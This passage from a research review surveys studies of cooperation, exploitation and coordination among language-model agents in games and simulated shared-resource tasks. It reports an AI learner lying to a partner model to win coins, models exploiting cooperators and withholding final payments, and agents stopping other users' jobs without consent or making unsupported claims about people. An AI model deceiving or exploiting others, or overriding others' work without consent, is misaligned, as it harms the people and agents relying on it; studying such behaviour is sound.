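The trained agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Some of this may come from failed training, since two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy behavior. If the agents from those two runs treated cooperators as the greedy agents did, agents from the other six would have earned about the same as their cooperative partners in Trust-and-Split, but still about 131 to their partners' 114 in Split No-Comm.

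To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the average reward when agents played themselves.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
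| No shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, the agent became greedy in every run, even when it trained with earlier versions of itself. This fits the earlier point that stored partners show only behaviour that has already appeared in training. Weis and colleagues got cooperation without a shaping term by training with varied partners, but those partners included random strategies from outside the agent's history.

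Storing earlier versions made a large difference only in Split No-Comm, and grouping by seed did so only in Trust-and-Split. Each average covers just three runs, so a single failed run can change it a lot, and the smaller differences in the table mean little.

### Training a new learner against a finished agent

Piche and colleagues then froze an agent and trained a new selfish learner against it in Trust-and-Split. The first agent they froze was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which they had not trained on the game. The learner, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps.

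Here the learner did discover lying. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in its written reasoning it worked on the arithmetic without considering whether the message might be false. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a similar outcome.

Both targets were set to low reasoning effort, so these results don't show how they would perform at higher effort. But general reasoning ability may not make up for a lack of training on the game. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained with its own bargaining gains as the reward earned more than twice as much in held-out negotiations as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

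New learners could not gain an advantage over frozen agents trained with Advantage Alignment, and they learned to cooperate. However, the test covers only one kind of learner, and a learner with a larger model or longer training might find a weakness.

### Failed runs and untested partners

The averages combine successful and failed runs. If the two failed runs in each game earned exactly the greedy reward, the other six averaged about 119 out of a possible 127.5 in Split No-Comm and about 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the eight runs was unstable.

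The failures seem at least partly technical. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words while playing diverged from those the training program calculated. This led to bad updates, and the model often stopped following the required answer format.

The researchers also tried Advantage Alignment on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Tuning the settings for Olmo 3 might have prevented this. There is evidence from several model families that ordinary training leads to greed, but from only one that Advantage Alignment prevents it.

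Training also requires information about how well each action turned out for the partner. A company that trains both agents has this information, but competitors are unlikely to share it. The trained agent no longer needs it, so a company could train an agent against copies of itself and then deploy it among unfamiliar agents. It is unclear whether the agent would still cooperate there, since all the learning partners in these experiments were Qwen models and every game had only two players.

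### ShapeLLM: steering a partner that is still learning

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's learning for its own benefit. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the earlier shaping methods M-FOS and SHAPER. SHAPER stores past observations in a recurrent network's internal memory. Language models lack such a memory, so ShapeLLM uses the prompt to supply the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome.

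Training consisted of trials, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner was an ordinary learner that updated after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward across all five episodes, so it could benefit from changes it had caused in its partner. Both agents used a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters and answered with a single word or letter.

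| Average reward per round | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply. It then held steady for a while, which kept its partner cooperating, and slowly reduced its remaining cooperation. By the end, the partner was cooperating almost every time even though the shaper almost always defected.

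The partner's reward of 0.10 is far below the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. DUOS also pushed its partner below this level. A likely reason is that the partner had nearly stopped defecting, so it had little chance to learn that defecting brought a higher reward. The same thing happened to the LIO agent that kept pulling the lever for too little reward.

The shaper exploited partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. To check whether the shaper's extra information could explain its advantage, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a running count to one of two ordinary learners. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the learner with the count seemed to benefit at first, but when its partner's actions were given different names, it ended up with the worse outcome in every run. The new names had changed what the partner tended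 to do at the start of training.

In Stag Hunt, by contrast, both agents benefited. Nine out of ten runs with ordinary learners ended with both agents hunting hare, while the shaper always led its partner to hunt stag. A selfish shaper has reason to do this, because a joint stag hunt gives it a payoff of 4 and no outcome gives it more.

The modified prisoner's dilemma gave the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3 and left its partner's payoffs unchanged. Exploiting the partner earned the shaper only 4, so it had no reason to defect, but it still had to influence its partner, which did have a reason to defect. The pair cooperated almost all the time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both rewards, but this made it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected.

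Shaping amplifies whatever the shaper's payoffs favour. In the main experiments, shapers were always paired with ordinary learners. In experiments with small networks, Meulemans and colleagues found that extortionists began to cooperate when they trained against each other, but it is unclear whether language-model shapers would do the same.

### Rewarding moral behaviour

Another approach is to reward a model for behaving well, whatever the game pays. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the same 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. They compared four rewards:

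- The selfish reward was the agent's own payoff.
- The norm-based reward was −3 for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise zero.
- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both agents' payoffs.
- The combined reward was the agent's own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm.

The combined reward favours tit-for-tat. Defecting always adds 1 to the agent's payoff in the current round, but after a partner has cooperated, the penalty turns that gain into a net loss of 2. After a partner has defected, the agent still gains 1 by defecting. The utilitarian reward, like the shared rewards described earlier, favours cooperation whatever the partner does.

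The models largely learned to act as their incentives encouraged. Tennant and colleagues trained each model five times against tit-for-tat. The selfish models learned to defect. The models with either norm-based penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian models learned to cooperate. When two models learned at the same time, those with the utilitarian or combined reward defected slightly more.

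The selfish models' defection against tit-for-tat is odd, since steady cooperation would have earned them 3 per round and steady defection earns 1. The likely reason is that training credited each move only with its immediate payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the standard version of the software used in both studies can't handle games with several steps, so they wrote their own. This result therefore probably shows what happens when a learner ignores future payoffs, and it is weaker evidence about repeated dilemmas than the results of Piche and colleagues.

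Tennant and colleagues trained models on a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on a moral reward for another 500. The models unlearned much of their defection, though they cooperated less during training than models trained on moral rewards from the start.

The models were then tested on four other two-player games with renamed actions. The norm-based models still almost never defected against a cooperator and mostly defected after a defection. The utilitarian models cooperated in every game, including one where defecting would have raised the players' total payoff. They had learned a habit of cooperating rather than the goal of raising the total, and a selfish partner could exploit that.

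Some of what the models learned also depended on the names used for the choices in training. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of those names, the models behaved differently because they couldn't apply the names in reverse. The models also repeated their trained choices in unrelated prompts that used the names but had no payoffs.

*MoralReason* (2025) extended this kind of training to written dilemmas, rewarding models for reasoning according to a chosen ethical theory. The learned reasoning carried over to new dilemmas for utilitarian and duty-based ethics, but not for virtue ethics. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, repeated the game-based training on models with up to 27 billion parameters. It made the largest model more resistant to instructions to behave unethically, but about 11 percentage points less accurate on a test of moral judgement.

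A norm is easier to apply than a utilitarian reward because it requires only the partner's last move, not the partner's payoff. But someone has to define the norm, and while "do not defect against a cooperator" is clear in a game with two labelled actions, it is much harder to specify in Harvest.

### Groups of models

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters in versions of Cleanup and Harvest and in a cooking game. All the agents received the same team reward, so they had no selfish reason to defect. The first problem was their lack of basic skill. In Cleanup, an untrained model fired the cleaning beam in 96% of its decisions but never turned to face the waste, and ordinary training on single movements raised the firing rate to 98%.

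Mao and Perrault then gave the models a menu of larger actions, such as "clean the nearest dirt", which a conventional program carried out. They also gave each agent its own adapter. In Cleanup, some agents now specialised in cleaning and others in eating, whereas agents that shared an adapter tended to behave alike.

Reward was a poor measure of cooperation. In one kitchen of the cooking game, a pair earned a high reward because one agent did all the work while the other stood idle. In Harvest, the reward barely changed during training, although the agents became much better at keeping patches of apples alive. These results show that small models can learn to divide work when they share a goal, but the experiments didn't test whether shaping works in groups with conflicting goals.

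*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers conflicting goals in much larger groups, but the populations adapt through simulated cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread. The strategies came from three commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Large groups came to consist mostly of selfish strategies in all three social dilemmas. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the dilemmas. Selfishness can therefore spread in a population of language models without further training.

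### From games to ordinary post-training

Experiments by Piche and colleagues support the claim that a model's cooperative habits can disappear if it is later trained on its own reward in a social dilemma. This is narrower than their conclusion that current models and post-training methods are not ready for real multi-agent settings. Developers usually train models on human preferences or on tasks with checkable answers, mostly without another learner whose interests conflict with the model's own, and the experiments don't show that such training leads to defection. They apply more directly to a company that keeps training its agent on profits from deals with other companies' agents.

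Newer commercial models are also harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B was. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models traded goods under written agreements, and they retaliated against a partner's defection in at least 89.5% of relevant games. But many also defected first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. By then the supplier could no longer retaliate, as in the last round of a repeated game.

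Models post-trained by different companies also behave differently. In Malenfant's (2026) *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent could either earn a reward for its own work or give up some reward to uncover a danger in its partner's task. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when doing so would have left it slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, helped in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. Both models answered questions about the payoffs correctly, so the difference wasn't due to a misunderstanding.

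That experiment used scripted partners that always used the help well. In the full game, two agents had to find the dangers, warn each other and act on the warnings. With a search cost of 0.15, GPT-5.6 Sol searched in 98.9% of cases and Fable 5 in 5.6%. A model can therefore look generous in one version of a game and selfish in another, without any training in between.

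## Language models placed under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules that language models play under, rather than training the models to behave differently under fixed rules. Their benchmark, CoopEval, tests six models in four social dilemmas, first with no added rule and then under repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Theory shows that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, but not which of them language models can use.

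### The games and the scores

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and used codes in place of action names, so that the models would be less likely to recognise a famous game.

Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, appeared above with the same payoffs. In the Traveler's Dilemma, players name a number from 2 to 5. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a second player decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the second player shares, and both get 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the second player keeps everything, the second player gets 20 and the investor gets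 nothing.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma those payoffs are 1 and 2 points, so an average of 1.84 points becomes a score of 0.84.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
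|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Results varied by game. Repetition did best in the Trust Game, and much of contracts' overall lead over mediation came from the public goods game. As with collective return, a middling score can hide exploitation. For example, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player always exploits the other scores 0.5.

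The models made more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models played each game only three times under each rule. Tewolde and colleagues therefore rely on averages rather than on results for individual combinations. The games are small, with two to four basic actions and at most three players, and the points are worth nothing outside the game.

Newer models have since replaced these six, but defection without an added rule does not seem limited to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the same prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

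### How the models chose a mediator or a contract

In CoopEval, the models design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposes one, and then all the players vote for every proposal they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

A proposed mediator lists one action for each possible number of delegating players. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a good mediator defects if one player delegates and cooperates if both do. Players can then delegate to the winning mediator as an extra action in the game.

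A proposed contract sets a payment for each action, which a player either collects from the others or pays to them. The winning contract applies only if every player signs it. If a player collects x for cooperating and pays y for defecting, the slope in p in the prisoner's dilemma is x + y − 1. Payments had to be whole numbers, so cooperation is dominant if x + y is at least 2. If both players cooperate, their payments cancel.

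The contract has to be much harsher in the Trust Game. The second player gains 10 by keeping a willing investor's money, so x and y must add up to more than 10. This may be why most models' contracts made cooperation stable in only 50% to 67% of Trust Game cases. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did.

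A group often needed only one good proposal, because weaker models could vote for a stronger model's design. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players signed the winning contracts even more reliably.

Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes correctly wrote in its reasoning that delegating was its best action, but then chose an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Larger groups are more likely to include a model that fails to delegate. In random draws from the six models, GPT-4o appears in 31% of pairs and 42% of groups of three.

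Contracts carry a different risk, because the payments can be larger than anything at stake in the game. Although the average score across models was high under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than it would have earned if every player had defected. It could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point by refusing to sign and contributing nothing. Its results varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it was sometimes "overly nice".

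### When better-scoring models displace the others

Users are likely to switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread according to their payoffs. The six models start with equal shares of a population. Each step multiplies a model's share by e raised to one tenth of its average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If a model consistently earns 0.1 points more than a rival, the ratio of its share to the rival's grows by a factor of about 22,000 over the 1,000 steps.

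Without an added rule, this process removes cooperation. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others exploited it. As GPT-4o died out, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With the added rules, scores rose to 0.99 under repetition and to essentially 1 under mediation and contracts. Reputation could not be tested this way because its games mix many partners and don't give a separate payoff for each pairing.

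The direction changes because the added rules can make cooperation more rewarding than defection. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. The earlier calculation for a mix of tit-for-tat players and permanent defectors implies that, at this average length, tit-for-tat earns more and so spreads once it makes up over a quarter of the population. Contracts and mediators can have the same effect by making defection unprofitable from the start.

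This process selects among six models that are already trained. None of them adapts, and no new model enters that could exploit a weakness. Some of the surviving populations may consist largely of one or two models playing copies of themselves, which is an easier test than cooperating with different models. The original mixed population is therefore better evidence of robust cooperation, even though its scores are lower.

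Early success was also a poor predictor of survival. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, presumably because it had been profiting from partners that disappeared.

### Why reputation did badly

Tewolde and colleagues proved that three rounds of history and an 80% chance of continuing are enough to sustain cooperation in equilibrium in these games. Reputation scored low because the models didn't use the records in a way that rewarded good behaviour.

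The models punished partners for defecting: when a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected against it 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. Many models also defected in the first round, before any record existed, especially in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

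Punishment can also spoil the records of agents that behave well. Suppose one partner in five always defects and everyone else defects only against it. After three rounds, the chance that a well-behaved agent has no defection on its record is 0.8³, or about 51%. Anyone who refuses to cooperate with past defectors, without checking whom they defected against, would refuse about half of the well-behaved agents.

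The models did worse when they also saw the histories of earlier partners, even though fuller records should solve this problem. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the reason may be "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can work out what a rule changes and how to respond. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation system gives the agent a history to interpret. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation, far more often than under the other rules.

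With the simpler records, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. This result fits the explanation above better than it fits the standard theory, under which a higher chance of another round should make a good reputation more valuable.

A different reputation system might work better. The models received no shared definition of a good record, and Tewolde notes that CoopEval tests only particular versions of each device. A platform could calculate a label such as "good" or "bad" under the Standing rule and show only that label. Small learning agents have also had trouble agreeing on a useful rule. Those trained by Song and colleagues, for example, learned to alternate between cooperation and defection.

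### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of four model families. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as CoopEval's, multiplied by 100. Each model played the one-round game 100 times.

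| Times the model cooperated | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

In a public goods game, Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before deciding. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps of reasoning, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. This comparison is useful because it uses the same underlying model throughout, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in ways other than reasoning.

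GPT-4o and o1 then played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups made up entirely of o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups made up entirely of GPT-4o.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each group had its own pool, and tokens contributed to it grew by 60% before being split equally among the group's members. If all seven copies joined the same group, a contributed token would return only 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

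Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 and put in five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. At low and medium reasoning effort, however, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens and rarely free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

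CoopEval complicates the idea that reasoning causes defection. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered directly defected as consistently as the reasoning models did. DeepSeek-V3 had already behaved this way in Li and Shirado's experiment. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

Tewolde and colleagues classify Qwen as a non-reasoning model, but it is weaker evidence on this point because CoopEval asked every model except the direct version of Gemini to think step by step. Li and Shirado found that the same instruction made GPT-4o less cooperative, so it may also help explain why GPT-4o cooperated only about half the time in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

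The instructions also differed. The two earlier studies gave the models no goal, so they measured the models' default behavior. CoopEval told its models to maximize their own points, and defection earns the most points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects there is following instructions. This is a sensible way to test whether rules work on selfish agents, but it reveals little about how models behave when nobody has told them to be selfish.

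### Cooperation between similar models

Two copies of a model may make the same choice because they reason the same way. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, its partner would switch too with probability b. Defecting then has an expected payoff of b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is less than the payoff of 2 from cooperating if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a player that considers only the effects of its own choice will still defect.

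Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

The models gave far too little weight to the source of the score. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt stated that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Anyone who supplied a false score could therefore get such a model to cooperate and then exploit it.

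When Kundu and colleagues based the similarity scores on how often models agreed about moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues rank this second among the devices, just above mediation, but they compare a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, so the similarity scores would rank fourth.

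### Changing the agents or changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues argue that efforts to make models more prosocial depend on the goodwill of the developers and users who deploy them. In an open system, someone can always enter a selfish agent, and agents that sacrifice their own payoff may lose out to it. In a small example, GPT-4o disappeared from the population when no rule was added. Similarly, models in experiments by Piche and colleagues became greedy when trained on their own reward. Rules can instead make cooperation serve an agent's own interest. Under CoopEval's rules, models cooperated even though their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs.

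The main objection is that CoopEval removes everything that makes rules difficult. Its program collects every payment, so a model can't sign a contract and then refuse to pay. Its mediators always carry out their published plans, and every player values a point equally. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs often can't be transferred in this way, for example when an owner is emotionally attached to an item that another agent would value less.

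Contracts did much worse in a simulated market where agents could break them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents completed 2,717 trades over 200 rounds under contracts, compared with 12,563 without any added rule. Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or about 21%. Many were reluctant to sign because they saw the penalty for breach as a risk and could trade directly instead. Honest traders gained little from the extra steps contracts required.

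Mediation worked well in the same market, because the mediator guaranteed that both sides of a trade would go through. A system in which agents had to pay to punish others performed worst, since each agent preferred to let someone else pay. CoopEval's ranking of contracts above mediation may therefore depend on perfect enforcement.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers still deceived buyers when the market relied on reputation alone, especially near the end of the simulation, when a good reputation had little future value. Adding warrants, which backed sellers' claims with money held in escrow, reduced this deception and made the market's results more stable. This supports changing the rules to add enforcement where reputation is not enough, provided that someone can hold the money and judge the claims.

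Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a central host protected agents from different organisations only while the host was honest. But they have a stake in this result, because they helped design the decentralised alternative they tested.

Changing the agents avoids the need for an enforcer. Piche and colleagues trained models with Advantage Alignment, and these models withstood a new selfish learner without any contract or mediator. But this approach relies on every developer making the same choice, and different developers' models can behave very differently. Malenfant found that Claude Fable 5 usually helped a partner to its own disadvantage, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

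Neither approach works fully without the other. A mediator can't help a model that doesn't delegate to it, and a reputation system does little for models that don't reward a good record. Repeating a game requires no payments or third party, and it worked well for pairs in the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust Game. But it recovered only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game with three players.

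## Frontier agents sharing resources in realistic tasks

The language models in CoopEval knew the payoffs and chose from a few labelled actions. An agent that books appointments in a shared calendar, or runs jobs on a shared computing budget, has only its user's instructions and a set of tools. It has to work out how much its actions will harm everyone else. Several 2026 studies tested frontier models on tasks like these. The models don't learn during the tasks, so the results show how already trained models behave, not how further training on their own rewards would change them.

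### Defection, miscoordination and misunderstanding

A group of agents can do poorly even if none of them defects. An agent defects when it serves its own user at the others' expense. Agents miscoordinate when they would all accept a better plan but never settle on one. An agent can also misunderstand the situation, for example by taking a colleague's mistake for an attack. Fines and contracts make defection less profitable, but they do little to help agents agree on a plan or correct a misunderstanding.

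One way to tell these failures apart is to check whether the agent's own user gained from what it did. Another is to give the agents better information and see whether the problem goes away. The second check is less reliable with language models, because a model told to give way may obey even though its user loses.

### One agent per user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share a resource. Either a single coordinator agent handled everyone's requests, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario. The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that a worse group result would point to poor coordination rather than a lack of skill.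 They turned 74 of the scenarios into a benchmark called MAMUBench.

The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value, and the clinic rows show the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
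|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

These gaps don't measure defection. A coordinator favours no user, but it also sees every request at once, so it would outperform even a team of perfectly unselfish agents if they shared information badly.

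### The shared computing budget

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to get a list of jobs done overnight. The jobs need more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than the shared budget allows. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The agents can start jobs and can shrink or stop jobs that are already running, including other researchers' jobs. The researchers describe their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, but don't give each job a numerical value.

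There is plenty of room for compromise. Some jobs have ten parts, and each part finished is worth less than the one before. The first three bring 63% of the total value, so a user can give up several parts and lose little. Teams mostly missed these chances to compromise. Teams that couldn't exchange messages did even worse, and achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

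Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once was 66% in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 82% and 25%. A team of sixteen Sonnet 5 agents therefore had fewer than two active agents on average, compared with between two and three in a team of four. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

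Most of the loss looks like miscoordination. An agent that never acts looks like a free-rider, but it leaves its own user's jobs undone too. Low scores in large teams were also associated with late starts and, especially, with tokens used on jobs that never finished, which helps nobody.

Takeovers, in which an agent stops or shrinks another agent's job without consent, are a better candidate for defection. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a high total can hide exploitation, as in Harvest. Opus 5 spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

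The takeover counts warrant some caution. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. This matters because the Claude models did best and one of the three authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to maximize the value of the work completed. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. A lead that can only advise can't stop an agent from pushing its own user's jobs, so its success is further evidence that these teams mainly lacked a plan.

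### Merging code before a deadline

In the second setting, four users each want a faulty code change repaired and merged before a release, but there is too little testing capacity for all four. Teams put the more valuable change first in 19% to 49% of the pairs of changes they merged, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator.

The remedy was to tell the agents the release manager's order of priorities. With that order and a lead whose first message cut the last change from the list, both models reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order alone. Sonnet 5 teams without a lead also needed an instruction to drop the last change, which suggests that knowing the order wasn't enough to make the lowest-ranked agent give way. This may be partly defection, although the version with a lead had only five runs per scenario.

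An agreed list of priorities also removes the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding whose work comes first. A manager can decide this within a company, but agents from different companies have no shared manager, and each owner has a reason to exaggerate the importance of its own request.

### Too polite at the clinic

The clinic's calendar is full, and urgent patients call during the morning. To succeed, an agent must book its patient before a deadline and find a new time for the routine patient who loses the slot. Each caller has an agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. In half of the 24 scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive over two to five calls. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in these scenarios, with 57% success for teams and 93% for the coordinator.

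The agents failed by asking for too little. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they usually booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a place on a waiting list, give self-care advice or suggest the emergency department. This wasn't defection, because it left the agents' own patients worse off.

Missing information explains only part of these failures. In the scattered scenarios, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed. More communication didn't necessarily help. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when the agents could share only patient notes and the calendar, and in 69.5% when they could also send messages.

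Three added instructions nearly solved the problem: book a same-day visit rather than an alternative, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both teams scored higher than the coordinators, but the coordinators didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better. The first instruction wouldn't work for the computing budget, where some agents have to hold back for the group to do well.

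### Orders placed before reading the messages

In the fourth setting, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people fill a shared food order or arrange a joint booking. One person asks for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

The main fault was that agents placed orders before reading their messages. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the request was in its context (the text the model could draw on when it acted) in only 47% to 67%. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in their context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

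The researchers reran failed cases under different rules:

| Failed runs that succeeded when repeated | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Having a lead made no real difference in this task, because a lead can also order too early. But in the computing task, somebody had to rank the jobs, and reading more messages wouldn't have settled the ranking.

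Unread messages are a case of misunderstanding, but they weren't the only problem. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude runs, agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish whether either behaviour caused the gap, or whether the agents were favouring their own users.

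### Three agents with incompatible instructions

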